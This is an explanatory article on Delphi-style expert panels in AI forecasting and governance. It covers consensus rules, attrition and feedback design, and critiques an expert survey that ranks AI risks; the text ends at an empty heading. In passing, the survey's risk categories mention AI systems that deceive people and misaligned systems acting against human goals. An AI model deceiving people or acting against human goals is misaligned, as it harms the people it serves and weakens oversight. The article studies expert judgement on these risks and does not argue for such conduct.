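# Modified Delphi and e-Delphi studies in AI forecasting and governance

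## How a Delphi study works, and what the modified and online versions change

The Delphi method is a way to collect judgements from a group of experts and let them revise those judgements. A research team sends a questionnaire to a panel, summarises the answers, returns the summary without names, and asks the same panel the same questions again. Panellists who see that others disagree can move their answers closer to the others' or keep them and explain why. After two or more such rounds, the team reports the panel's judgements, for example as a median estimate with its spread, or as a list of statements with the share of panellists who support each.

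Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. It is named after the Greek oracle, an association its inventors disliked. The method spread from defence to technology forecasting, medicine, business and public policy. Researchers now use it on artificial intelligence (AI), where many pressing questions have no past cases to count. These include how likely a given harm is, which risks a regulator should address first, and which safeguards are worth their cost. Many of the AI studies called Delphi studies use a modified or online version of the method.

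### The RAND procedure

The early Delphi experiment that later writers cite most often concerned nuclear war. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the experiment, which aimed to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. According to the handbook *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), the experts had to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose the best set of industrial targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a prescribed amount. The alternative was a long and costly data collection, followed by computer models that were almost too large for the machines of the time and would still have depended on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

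Seven experts took part: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a hundredfold spread. After further questionnaires the range was 167 to 360, a little over twofold. This narrowing is evidence only of agreement, because nobody could check the answer against an event. With seven people, the full range also depends heavily on one or two of them, so a single expert who gave up an extreme figure could account for much of the narrowing.

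Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described the general technique as four questionnaires, each used to refine the answer to a given question. After a round, the researchers calculate the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and show it to the panel. They invite anyone whose answer lies outside it to defend the answer or reconsider. The other panellists then see the defences and can accept them or reply. Dalkey, in *Delphi*, also had panellists exchange reasons and counter-arguments between rounds, so an expert with unusual knowledge can influence the group as well as be influenced by it.

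The researchers fixed the question in the bombing experiment, but a 1964 RAND forecasting study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer began more openly. It covered six topics, including automation, population control and space progress. According to Linstone and Turoff, the respondents first suggested developments that might occur, and the group then estimated the year by which each had a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Writers who refer to a classical Delphi usually mean one that starts this way, with the panel supplying the items it will later rate.

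Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, named three basic features of the method: answers that are anonymous to the group, controlled feedback over several rounds, and a statistical score for the group's opinion. Considering the repeated rounds separately from the feedback is useful because each guards against a different fault of ordinary committees.

Anonymity keeps rank, reputation and force of personality from deciding the outcome. It also lets people change their minds without doing so in front of colleagues. Repeated rounds let panellists revise their first impressions using information that only some members had at the start. Controlled feedback, the summary of ratings and reasons that the researchers send out between rounds, keeps the discussion on topic and prevents frequent speakers from dominating it. Because the result is summarised statistically, as a median and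 a spread, the panel does not need to agree on a single text. The last dissenters' answers can be included unchanged, without the pressure they would face in a committee that must sign one report.

How well these protections work is disputed. In *Delphi Assessment*, a hostile review that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) argued that the agreement in Delphi studies came from manipulated group suggestion and was not real consensus. The objection has force because anonymity hides who holds a view but not how many people hold it. A panellist who learns that three quarters of the group gave a higher number may raise their own for good reasons or to avoid being the odd one out, and the revised number looks the same either way. Written reasons help a reader tell the two apart, which is one argument for giving panellists more than medians as feedback.

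### What the modified versions change

A modified Delphi is a Delphi study that departs from the classical form, most often by giving the panel prepared statements in the first round. The term dates back to at least 1974, when Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities*, a handbook for a NASA centre, discussed modified Delphi techniques. The label covers several quite different changes, and a study may make more than one of them.

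The most common modification is to seed the first round. The researchers write the opening statements from the literature, interviews or an existing taxonomy, and the panel starts by rating them. A team that included Papavero did this for a framework to assess AI-based health technologies. The experts scored topics from an established European assessment model and twenty more that the team had found in the literature. Seeding saves a round, and the panel doesn't have to come up with the first statements. It also makes the panel less likely to miss a well-documented issue.

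The drawback of starting with prepared statements is that the researchers' view of the subject frames everyone else's. Linstone and Turoff's list of common reasons for failure begins with the team overspecifying the structure and leaving no room for other perspectives. A panel can agree strongly on forty statements and still think that the important one is missing. The usual remedy is an open text box in the first round, although this creates a smaller problem. Panelists can't rate a statement proposed in round one until round two, so they need a third round to revise their ratings.

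Another change is to run fewer rounds. Papavero's team used two. Dalkey's experiments give some support for stopping early, since the spread of answers shrank with each round, and most between the first and the second. But a short study gives panellists less chance to consider each other's arguments. If the researchers ask outlying panellists for their reasons in round two and then stop, nobody else on the panel reads those reasons. A study with two questionnaires may also give panellists no chance to revise their answers, if the first is an open round and the second is the only rating.

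Some teams let the panel talk between ratings. Helmer-Hirschberg allowed for simplified face-to-face versions in 1967, and the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi for numerical estimates, includes a discussion step. In a discussion, panellists can quickly discover that half of them read "severe harm" as deaths and the other half as financial loss, which written rounds may never uncover. But they also know who is speaking, so some panellists can dominate the others, which anonymity was meant to prevent. Collecting the second rating in private limits this influence, because panellists who kept quiet in the discussion can still disagree with a senior colleague.

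Admitting new panellists midway undermines the logic of a Delphi study more than any other change. Teams do it to replace people who have left or to fill a gap in expertise. Newcomers have no earlier answer to revise and, if the team shows them the round-one summary, they see the group's view before forming their own. The totals also stop being comparable between rounds. Suppose six of ten panellists call a safeguard essential, which is 60 per cent. Six newcomers join for the second round and all call it essential, while none of the original ten changes their answer. The figure is now 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent, which a reader could easily mistake for growing agreement. A team that needs newcomers can avoid this by reporting the change separately for those who answered in both rounds.

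### Online, real-time and Policy Delphi

An e-Delphi is a Delphi study delivered online. Turoff's short definition in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Delphi Method* describes a method that usually involves anonymous responses, feedback to the group and a chance to revise earlier judgements, and that researchers can run by post or computer. In 1974, Sackman likewise counted postal forms, personal interviews and online consoles as equally conventional. Moving a study to the web makes it cheaper and faster, and makes a panel spread over several continents practical, but it does not fix a poor set of statements or an unbalanced panel.

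In a Delphi study, whether online or on paper, "anonymous" usually means that panellists do not know who gave which answer. The researchers do know, so that they can send reminders, show each panellist their own earlier rating beside the group's, and compare one round with the next. Sackman noted that a study director may publish the panellists' names and affiliations, so long as individual answers stay unattributed. This protection is weak in a small field, where panellists can recognise the writer of a paragraph of reasoning by its style.

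Real-time Delphi is a larger departure because it has no rounds. Linstone and Turoff described an early form in which a computer did most of the work of compiling the group's results, and Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease published a web-based version in 2006. A panellist logs in, answers a question and immediately sees the current median, the interquartile range and the reasons others have given. The software may flag an answer far from the rest. Panellists can return and change their answers as often as they like until the organisers close the site.

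A real-time study removes weeks of waiting but has two drawbacks. Linstone and Turoff pointed out that the organisers must decide how the exchange will work before it starts, whereas a team working in rounds can rewrite a confusing question or follow up on a surprising answer. The feedback is also uneven. The first person to log in sees almost none of the group's responses, while the last sees nearly all of them, and someone who visits only once, on the opening day, never learns what the panel came to think. The share of panellists who returned therefore matters in a real-time study, much as the dropout rate does in a study with rounds.

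Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1970 for a different purpose, to bring out the range of positions on a policy question and the arguments for each rather than to reach agreement. Organisers often ask panellists to rate how desirable and how feasible an option is separately. A panellist can then say that a licensing scheme for powerful AI models would be excellent but has no chance of passing, whereas a single scale of support would combine those judgements into a middling score. A panel split in two may be just what the organisers wanted to find, in Europe's Policy Delphi work on AI as elsewhere, so it is a mistake to read such a split as a failure to reach consensus.

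### Where the label stops

No agreed boundary separates a modified Delphi from an ordinary survey. Linstone and Turoff declined to define Delphi strictly, partly because some chapter in their own collection would have violated the definition, and partly because they thought a technique stops progressing once people can define it exactly. Sackman wanted a definition firm enough to criticise, so he listed eleven characteristics. Under his list, the items could come from the director, the participants or both, so a first round seeded with prepared items, for which a study is now called "modified", would have counted as conventional in 1974.

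A study can be called a modified Delphi even if it has only one round. In *Validity and transferability of Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence*, Fasterholdt, Schrøder and colleagues (2026) used what they call a modified Delphi technique to test MAS-AI, a framework that helps hospitals decide whether an AI product is worth adopting. At four workshops in Denmark, Canada and Italy between November 2021 and October 2023, 95 participants used a questionnaire to rate the importance of the framework's nine domains and their subtopics from 0 to 3. The team had decided beforehand to treat agreement as stable if at least 70 per cent rated a domain moderately or highly important in the first round. All nine domains met this threshold in all three countries, and the team judged a second round unnecessary.

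Each participant therefore answered once. Two of the workshops held group sessions, but these came after the questionnaire and led to no second rating. Fasterholdt and colleagues concede that the study could be called a validation survey. They keep the Delphi name because they planned the study with that method in mind and presented it to participants that way, and they cite earlier writers who accept a single round when time or money is short. Limited resources are a reasonable justification for stopping after one round, but the study still lacks the second ratings that another round would have produced. Fasterholdt and colleagues nonetheless list the systematic, iterative character of the Delphi process among the strengths of their approach.

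Their results show where another round might have mattered. Every Danish respondent who answered rated the legal domain moderately or highly important, as did 91 per cent of the Canadians. The Italian figure was 71 per cent, an average of three subtopic scores, one of them 63 per cent, because the Italian workshop did not collect ratings for whole domains. Fasterholdt and colleagues speculate that engineers in the Italian group may have underrated legal and ethical questions, and they allow that a second round might have been useful. In a Delphi study, the Italians would have seen the gap and could have explained it.

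Readers can settle most doubtful cases by asking whether the same people saw the group's answers and could then rate the same items again. The bombing experiment passes this test, as does a real-time study whose panellists come back to their answers. The MAS-AI study fails it, and so would a questionnaire that researchers send out twice with no feedback in between, or a pair of workshops with different people at each. Anonymity is deliberately not part of the test, so a face-to-face version with a second rating can pass, but readers then have to ask separately whether senior participants swayed the others.

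A study that fails the test is a one-round survey. It can still be a good source on what experts thought before they heard from one another, but it is open to the same questions as any survey about who answered and how the researchers worded the items. The methods section usually gives the details needed to apply the test: how many times the panel rated each item, what the feedback contained, and how many of the first-round respondents stayed to the end.

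## Running the rounds and deciding what counts as consensus

A team running a Delphi study has to decide what the panel will rate, who sits on it, what panellists see between rounds and when to stop. Most experiments on these choices come from medicine, where researchers use Delphi studies to agree on core outcome sets, the short lists of results that every trial of a treatment should report. Researchers have no correct list to compare a panel's list with, so these experiments can measure agreement but not accuracy. The same limit applies to most panels that rate AI risks or safeguards.

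### Writing the statements

In *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, Hassan, Coert and colleagues (2026) set out to develop rules for AI systems that help surgeons make clinical decisions. As is usual, they derived their statements from the literature. They searched four databases for work published up to 2024, analysed 80 articles and sorted the findings into four themes: technical design, clinical use, ethics and safety, and bias and fairness. They drew candidate items from these themes, and an expert panel refined them over several rounds into a 19-item framework.

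This kind of seeding bases the agenda on published work, so with AI the date of the search matters as much as the search terms. The surgical framework appeared in February 2026, more than a year after its literature coverage ended, so that literature would not have included a hazard that surgeons first encountered in 2025.

Researchers also filter the answers to an open first round. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five studies in which mental health professionals answered six open questions about schizophrenia. The researchers matched the answers to categories in an international classification and kept the categories that at least 5 per cent of the experts had mentioned. That threshold is sensible for listing common needs, but it would be a poor way to collect rare, severe AI hazards, which perhaps two specialists in a hundred would think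 of.

Ambiguous wording causes problems in both kinds of study. Sackman compared one-sentence items about complex future events to inkblots, because each expert imagines and rates a different event. A statement such as "Independent experts should test advanced AI models" is also ambiguous, since panellists may disagree about who is independent, which models are advanced and whether the testing comes before release. A trial run with a few people outside the panel will catch many of these ambiguities.

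Long questionnaires also encourage snap judgements. Sackman timed himself on a 207-item Delphi questionnaire about home communications and needed 65 minutes, or 19 seconds an item. He told the study's director that he had no confidence in answers given at that speed. In the studies that Barrios and colleagues analysed, the researchers expected panellists to judge between 160 and 184 categories in a round of about 15 minutes, or five to six seconds each. That may be enough time to say whether a category is relevant, but it is hardly enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

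### Choosing and keeping the panel

No formula gives the right panel size. The five schizophrenia studies had 777 first-round participants in total, while Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, argued that six senior experts can be enough, because in their exercises the sixth expert added no new kind of reasoning. That argument supports small panels for collecting reasons, but not for measuring the percentage who agree, because one person accounts for 17 percentage points in a panel of six and only 2.5 in a panel of forty.

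It is not settled how much expertise matters in a Delphi panel, even though panellists are called experts. In *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, OBrien (1978) reviewed comparisons of expert and lay groups and found little difference between the groups in all but one. In one comparison, 26 specialists and 25 housewives gave very similar forecasts about communications services in the home. The exception was a study of health planning, in which experts produced better plans and consumers produced more innovative ones. Many of these comparisons had no correct answer to check against, so they are better evidence that the groups held similar opinions than that they were equally knowledgeable.

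Speed and Metwally did find a gap between junior and senior practitioners. Eight less experienced practitioners gave written reasons for their answers about strength training, and only 38 per cent of those reasons matched the senior panel's logic. But the senior panel was the standard of comparison, so the result could hardly have favoured the juniors.

*The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) points out that when groups on a panel disagree and the team pools their scores, the result depends on how many members each group has. Suppose 90 per cent of AI company engineers support a measure and 10 per cent of civil-society experts do. A panel of thirty engineers and ten civil-society experts would show 70 per cent support, while a panel of ten engineers and thirty civil-society experts would show 30 per cent. Reporting each group's scores separately avoids this problem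 and takes little extra work.

With an open invitation, part of this decision depends on who has the time and interest to reply. Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, invited every member of an international federation for obesity surgery. In the first round 272 people answered at least one question, and 123 (45 per cent) did so in the second. Retention is often higher. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, lost between 11 and 26 per cent of each group between rounds. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave, so attrition may change the balance of opinion on a panel as well as its size.

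### What panellists see between rounds

Sackman charged that Delphi agreement is only group suggestion, because a panellist who sees the group's median has in effect been given the "correct" answer. One of his examples was a 1938 experiment in which the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to estimate the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. The true figure was around 35,000. Without any information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When the same people saw past figures that McGregor had multiplied by five, the middle half ran from 160,000 to 180,000, so they nearly agreed on a number that was badly wrong. McGregor gave them false facts rather than other people's opinions, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to a Delphi study, but it does show that a narrow spread is weak evidence of accuracy.

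Olaf Helmer, one of the method's developers, dismissed the critique as a "singularly vituperative attack" based mostly on misconception, and according to OBrien a journal devoted a whole issue to the responses in 1975. Later experiments answer the critique better. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of individual answers, two in which they did worse and two ties. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. These results would be hard to explain if feedback produced only conformity. However, Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and the results are less reassuring for questions whose answers nobody can check.

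Researchers have since run randomised trials inside real Delphi studies. The two main ones varied whose scores panellists saw, and did not compare showing scores with showing reasons. Brookes and colleagues ran three trials, on surgery for colorectal cancer, surgery for oesophageal cancer, and breast reconstruction. Patients and health professionals rated items from 1 to 9. Before the second round, half of each group saw only their own group's scores, and the other half saw both groups' scores side by side.

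Seeing both groups' scores did not make people change more answers, but it did bring patients and professionals closer on which items to keep. In the colorectal study, agreement was 74 per cent when people saw both groups' scores and 65 per cent when they saw only their own group's. The equivalent figures were 94 and 82 per cent in the breast study, and 78 and 65 per cent in the oesophageal study. The oesophageal comparison is the weakest, because the two arms received different lists of items. Patients had rated passing blood higher than professionals had, and in round two 79 per cent of patients who saw only patients' scores called it essential, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw both. But although professionals gave more weight than patients to the number of lymph nodes removed, patients who saw the professionals' scores were less likely to call it essential.

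In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison in a prostate cancer study with 79 outcomes and added a third arm that saw one combined score. They found no meaningful difference. However, patients and professionals had already agreed on 84 to 91 per cent of outcomes in round one, so there was little disagreement for feedback to reduce, and each arm had only about 15 professionals. The two results are compatible if the choice of feedback matters mainly when groups disagree widely at the start. AI developers and their critics probably do, so panels that include both have good reason to show each group's scores separately.

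There is less evidence on how statistics and reasons each affect panellists. Brookes and colleagues describe a trial by Meijering and Tobi in which some panellists received only reasons and others reasons with statistics. Both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but those who saw only reasons agreed less. Barrios and colleagues cite earlier work in which arguments changed people's opinions less than statistics did. Statistics therefore seem to produce much of a panel's convergence, as Sackman feared. A team can investigate this by asking panellists who change a rating to explain why.

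MacLennan and colleagues asked participants why they had changed their scores. Of the 110 people who explained a change, 51 per cent mentioned time to reflect and 33 per cent mentioned other people's scores. People may not notice or admit that they followed the crowd, so the 33 per cent could be too low. Even so, some revision probably comes from a second look at the question and would happen without feedback. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, found that people also changed scores because they thought about an item from someone else's position, which feedback made easier.

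Experts can change few of their ratings between rounds. In the five studies that Barrios and colleagues analysed, the 628 experts who stayed kept 88.8 per cent of their ratings after seeing what share of the panel had called each category relevant. Support usually grew in the next round if at least 75 per cent had called a category relevant, and usually fell if fewer had. Barrios and colleagues therefore recommend 75 per cent as the threshold for consensus.

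That recommendation goes further than the evidence. Every panellist saw the feedback, so there was no comparison group. The instructions also asked for a list as short as possible, so experts who saw 65 per cent support for a category may have crossed it off as borderline, as Barrios and colleagues acknowledge. In a study without that instruction, the turning point could lie elsewhere or not exist.

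Extra feedback does not necessarily help a panel set priorities either. Chalmers and colleagues showed half their panel a list of the five top-rated items alongside the usual medians, and it made almost no difference. Of the 97 items, the number rated critical rose from 58 in round one to 70 in round two in one half of the panel, and from 53 to 66 in the other. Panellists using a rating scale can call everything important, so if a regulator can act on only five AI risks, the panel should rank the candidate risks or divide a fixed number of points among them.

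### Deciding when to stop

In the classical procedure, as OBrien describes it, the rounds continue until they no longer significantly change the panel's views. This tests stability, meaning how little the answers change between rounds, and not agreement, meaning how close together the answers are within a round. A panel that splits evenly over a licensing scheme in rounds two and three is stable, and a fourth round would waste its time. If 78 per cent support the scheme but many panellists are still changing their answers, there is agreement without stability, and the team should run another round.

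Researchers have to check stability person by person. If five panellists move from 3 to 4 and five others move from 4 to 3, the totals stay the same even though ten people have changed their ratings.

Many teams instead run a fixed number of rounds and then apply a consensus rule, the numerical test for whether the panel agrees on an item. Often they don't say what the rule is. In a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) found that about 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Barrios and colleagues report that among studies that state a percentage, it ranges from 50 to 97, with a median of 75. A team that picks its rule after seeing the answers can usually find one that its favoured items pass. von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, adds that measuring consensus is an important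 part of the analysis even though consensus is not the aim of the technique, so a clear definition matters even to a team that is content to report a split.

MacLennan and colleagues suggest checking agreement after each round against thresholds set in advance and running another round only if necessary. This means less work for the panel, but it also gives each item several chances to reach the threshold, and the team stops when it does. Requiring stable answers as well makes the team less likely to stop on temporary agreement. Extra rounds may also produce false agreement, since Sackman suspected that by the third or fourth round some dissenters give in just to avoid another questionnaire.

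### One set of ratings under several rules

Suppose forty experts rate a proposed AI safeguard from 1, not important, to 5, essential. One gives it 1, three give it 2, ten give it 3, fourteen give it 4 and twelve give it 5. The median is 4, and 26 of the 40, or 65 per cent, rate it 4 or 5. The middle half of the ratings runs from 3 to 5, so the interquartile range is 2.

Suppose eight of the fourteen experts who rated it 3 or lower leave before round two, and everyone else repeats their first answer. The same 26 supporters then make up 81 per cent of a panel of 32.

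| Consensus rule | All 40 experts | The 32 who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Median of at least 4 | Pass (4) | Pass (4) |
| At least 50% rate it 4 or 5 | Pass (65%) | Pass (81%) |
| At least 70% rate it 4 or 5, and under 15% rate it 1 or 2 | Fail (65% and 10%) | Pass (81% and at most 13%) |
| At least 75% rate it 4 or 5 | Fail (65%) | Pass (81%) |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | Fail (2) | Pass (1) |
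| At least 80% within one point of the median | Pass (90%) | Pass (at least 88%) |
| More than half exactly on the median | Fail (35%) | Fail (44%) |

Before anyone leaves the panel, a team could truthfully report either that 90 per cent of members were within one point of the median or that the item failed the usual 75 per cent rule. On a five-point scale with a median of 4, the first statement means only that few people chose 1 or 2, though it sounds like near-unanimity. The third rule in the table adapts one that Brookes and colleagues and MacLennan and colleagues both applied to a nine-point scale. Its second half protects against a hostile minority, which a simple percentage of supporters can hide.

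After the departures, three items that had failed to reach consensus now pass, although nobody has changed their mind. The usual warning signs are missing. Four fifths of the panel stayed, which is respectable, and individual answers would appear perfectly stable between rounds because the people who left have no second answer to compare.

The simplest way to detect the problem is to recalculate round one using only the 32 who stayed. Their support was already 81 per cent, so it did not rise. The team should also compare the leavers' first answers with the rest of the panel's. All eight leavers had rated the safeguard 3 or lower, compared with six of the 32 who stayed. If leaving had nothing to do with opinion, the chance of drawing all eight from the fourteen doubters would be about 1 in 26,000. Finally, the team can count the leavers at their last known rating to see whether an item's consensus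 depends on who left. It does if the item passes without them and fails with them. Here, including them brings support back to 65 per cent.

Real cases are rarely so clear, and averages can hide them. MacLennan and colleagues compared first-round scores and found a mean of 6 among participants who dropped out and 5.8 among those who stayed. This is reassuring overall, but a mean across 79 outcomes could hide strong disagreement about two or three of them. The comparison is most useful when made item by item, especially for items that cross the threshold between rounds.

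### Keeping the conditions and reasons

A percentage of agreement can also mislead when no panelist drops out. One expert might rate pre-release testing 5, assuming that outsiders will run it, while another rates it 2, assuming that the developer will. They may hold the same view even though their scores suggest they disagree. Two experts who both answer 4 may also have incompatible reasons. Speed and Metwally object that Delphi studies often lose the conditions behind experts' answers in pursuit of a single figure.

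Their alternative combines a small senior panel with an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which summarises the literature and answers the questionnaire alongside the experts. The method classifies items by both ratings and reasons. Strong consensus requires at least 75 per cent agreement and shared reasons. Conditional consensus covers items with varied ratings that common conditions can reconcile, and operational consensus covers items with 67 to 74 per cent agreement and only minor reservations. All other items are classified as divergent.

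The categories preserve information that a percentage discards, but they also make consensus easier to declare. In the strength-training study, 60 of 159 items reached strong consensus and 94 reached conditional consensus. Most of the agreement therefore depended on one facilitator's judgement that differing scores were compatible. The panel had only six members, so the operational band can only mean that four of them agreed.

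The survey also had only one round, so the experts could not confirm or reject the facilitator's reading. In a further round, the panel could rate each condition as a new statement, such as "outside testers should have full access to the model". The evidence for the AI component is also inconsistent. Speed and Metwally report in their results that Gemini fully matched 38 of 40 published expert conclusions (95 per cent), but in their discussion they give 84 per cent of 32 items.

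### Reporting the study

Readers can make these checks only if the team publishes the necessary details. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for reporting consensus studies in biomedicine, developed through a modified Delphi process. It covers every consensus method, and according to its explanation and elaboration document, researchers in related fields, such as the social sciences, may also find it useful. Authors who follow it have to report how they defined consensus and how they chose the panel. Omitting these details was among the examples of poor reporting in the project's 2022 protocol. DELPHISTAR, another guideline from 2024, covers only Delphi studies, in the health and social sciences.

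Following a checklist makes it easier to recognise weaknesses such as a 50 per cent threshold or a self-selected panel, but disclosing them doesn't make the evidence of agreement any stronger. For an AI study, the most useful additions are the exact statements in each round, the feedback the panel saw, and a file of anonymous individual ratings with a code that links each person's answers across rounds. With that file, anyone can apply a different consensus rule or remove the effect of dropouts. In a small field, the team may have to leave out job titles and employers to keep panellists anonymous.

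## Ranking AI risks and governance measures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what was in effect a three-round modified e-Delphi. From September to November 2025, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. These categories came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which uses them to sort 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Of the experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

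### How the panel rated the risks

Experts first said which of the 24 risks they knew about, and then rated the severity of only those. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. This method records uncertainty that a single rating, such as "severe", would mostly hide. If an expert gives the five levels 5, 15, 30, 35 and 15 points, the expected severity is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the chance of catastrophic harm is 15 per cent.

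The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In later rounds the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, one another's comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments, and could revise their answers.

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

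| Risk | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

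"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means races that push developers or states to release unsafe systems.

Even with mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: three from the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more. The team described the mitigations in one sentence because it feared that details would anchor the answers, and it accepts that experts may have imagined different policies. The results therefore can't show which policy would help. The scores on either side of the 10 per cent line are also close. The five risks above it scored 11 or 12 per cent, while AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals, scored 9.

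### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel also rated seven groups on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and other affected people had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, but affected people scored 2 or 3 for responsibility on most of them. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks.

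Saeri and colleagues argue that the people best placed to reduce the risks therefore have too little reason to do so. They add that the same split is normal in aviation and medicine, where enforced standards and liability law compensate for it, but that such rules for AI are new or missing. The panel's ratings support the first claim. The panel did not rate the claim about new or missing rules, which is the researchers' own reading of AI governance.

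Few panellists came from the groups that the panel held most responsible. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known, nine worked for frontier AI companies and twelve for governments. The word "responsible" also covered a duty to act, the ability to act, and a part in causing the harm. One panellist rated regulators as minimally responsible for AI fraud and compared holding them responsible to holding judges responsible for crimes. Someone who gave regulators a 5 because they should make the rules might not disagree with that panellist.

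Across most risks, the panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, compared these ratings with 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents on AI. It found a large mismatch in finance. The panel's median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad area of risk mentioned the sector. Health care showed a similar gap. However, the collection of documents mostly leaves out general laws, and both sectors are already heavily regulated, so the comparison doesn't show that protections are missing, though it is a reasonable guide to where to check.

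### What counts as a catastrophe

The most quoted result, that 18 of 24 risks reach 10 per cent, depends on a broad definition of catastrophe. More than a million deaths would count, as would a financial loss above $100 billion or an intangible harm such as a global loss of privacy. Spread over five years, the financial threshold is $20 billion a year worldwide, and one panellist concluded that losses from AI-enabled scams had already passed that figure. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good overall.

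If some experts think the threshold has already been crossed and others are picturing mass deaths, their average describes neither view. For example, when four fifths of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and one fifth put it at 90 per cent, the average is almost 19 per cent. That is close to the figures for the highest-ranked risks, although most of the panel thinks catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. A median for each risk would show whether a minority is pulling up the average.

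The top five severity scores differ by only 0.05, far too little to establish an order. Expected severity also treats the five levels as evenly spaced, although the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold from one level to the next. Competitive dynamics can therefore tie with dangerous capabilities despite having a chance of catastrophe five percentage points lower. Ordering the risks by chance of catastrophe would replace false information in the top five with misalignment, which stood at about 17 per cent under business as usual. That order is more useful for a regulator worried mainly about the worst outcomes.

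Saeri and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more than that in damage each year. They accept that the thresholds for money, deaths and intangible harms may not be equivalent, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. They call that line a descriptive reference level and say the percentages represent expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

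Their conclusions are less cautious. They argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and cite two guidelines, one of them on dam safety. That comparison is valid only if the 10 per cent is a credible probability of a comparable harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's online summary, also omits the caveat from its headline finding that the 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10 per cent.

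Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues reply that the definitions differ, since one tournament required 800 million deaths and their scale required one million. This is a good reason not to treat the tournament figures as a refutation, but it doesn't support the panel's figures. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, a forecast of 2 per cent would be consistent with a panel average of 20 per cent.

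They acknowledge that their panellists are not proven forecasters, that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. Panels that estimate specific cyber risks can avoid some of the problems of definition by describing one event in detail, but their results can still be affected by who volunteers.

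### Different panels and an unclear consensus rule

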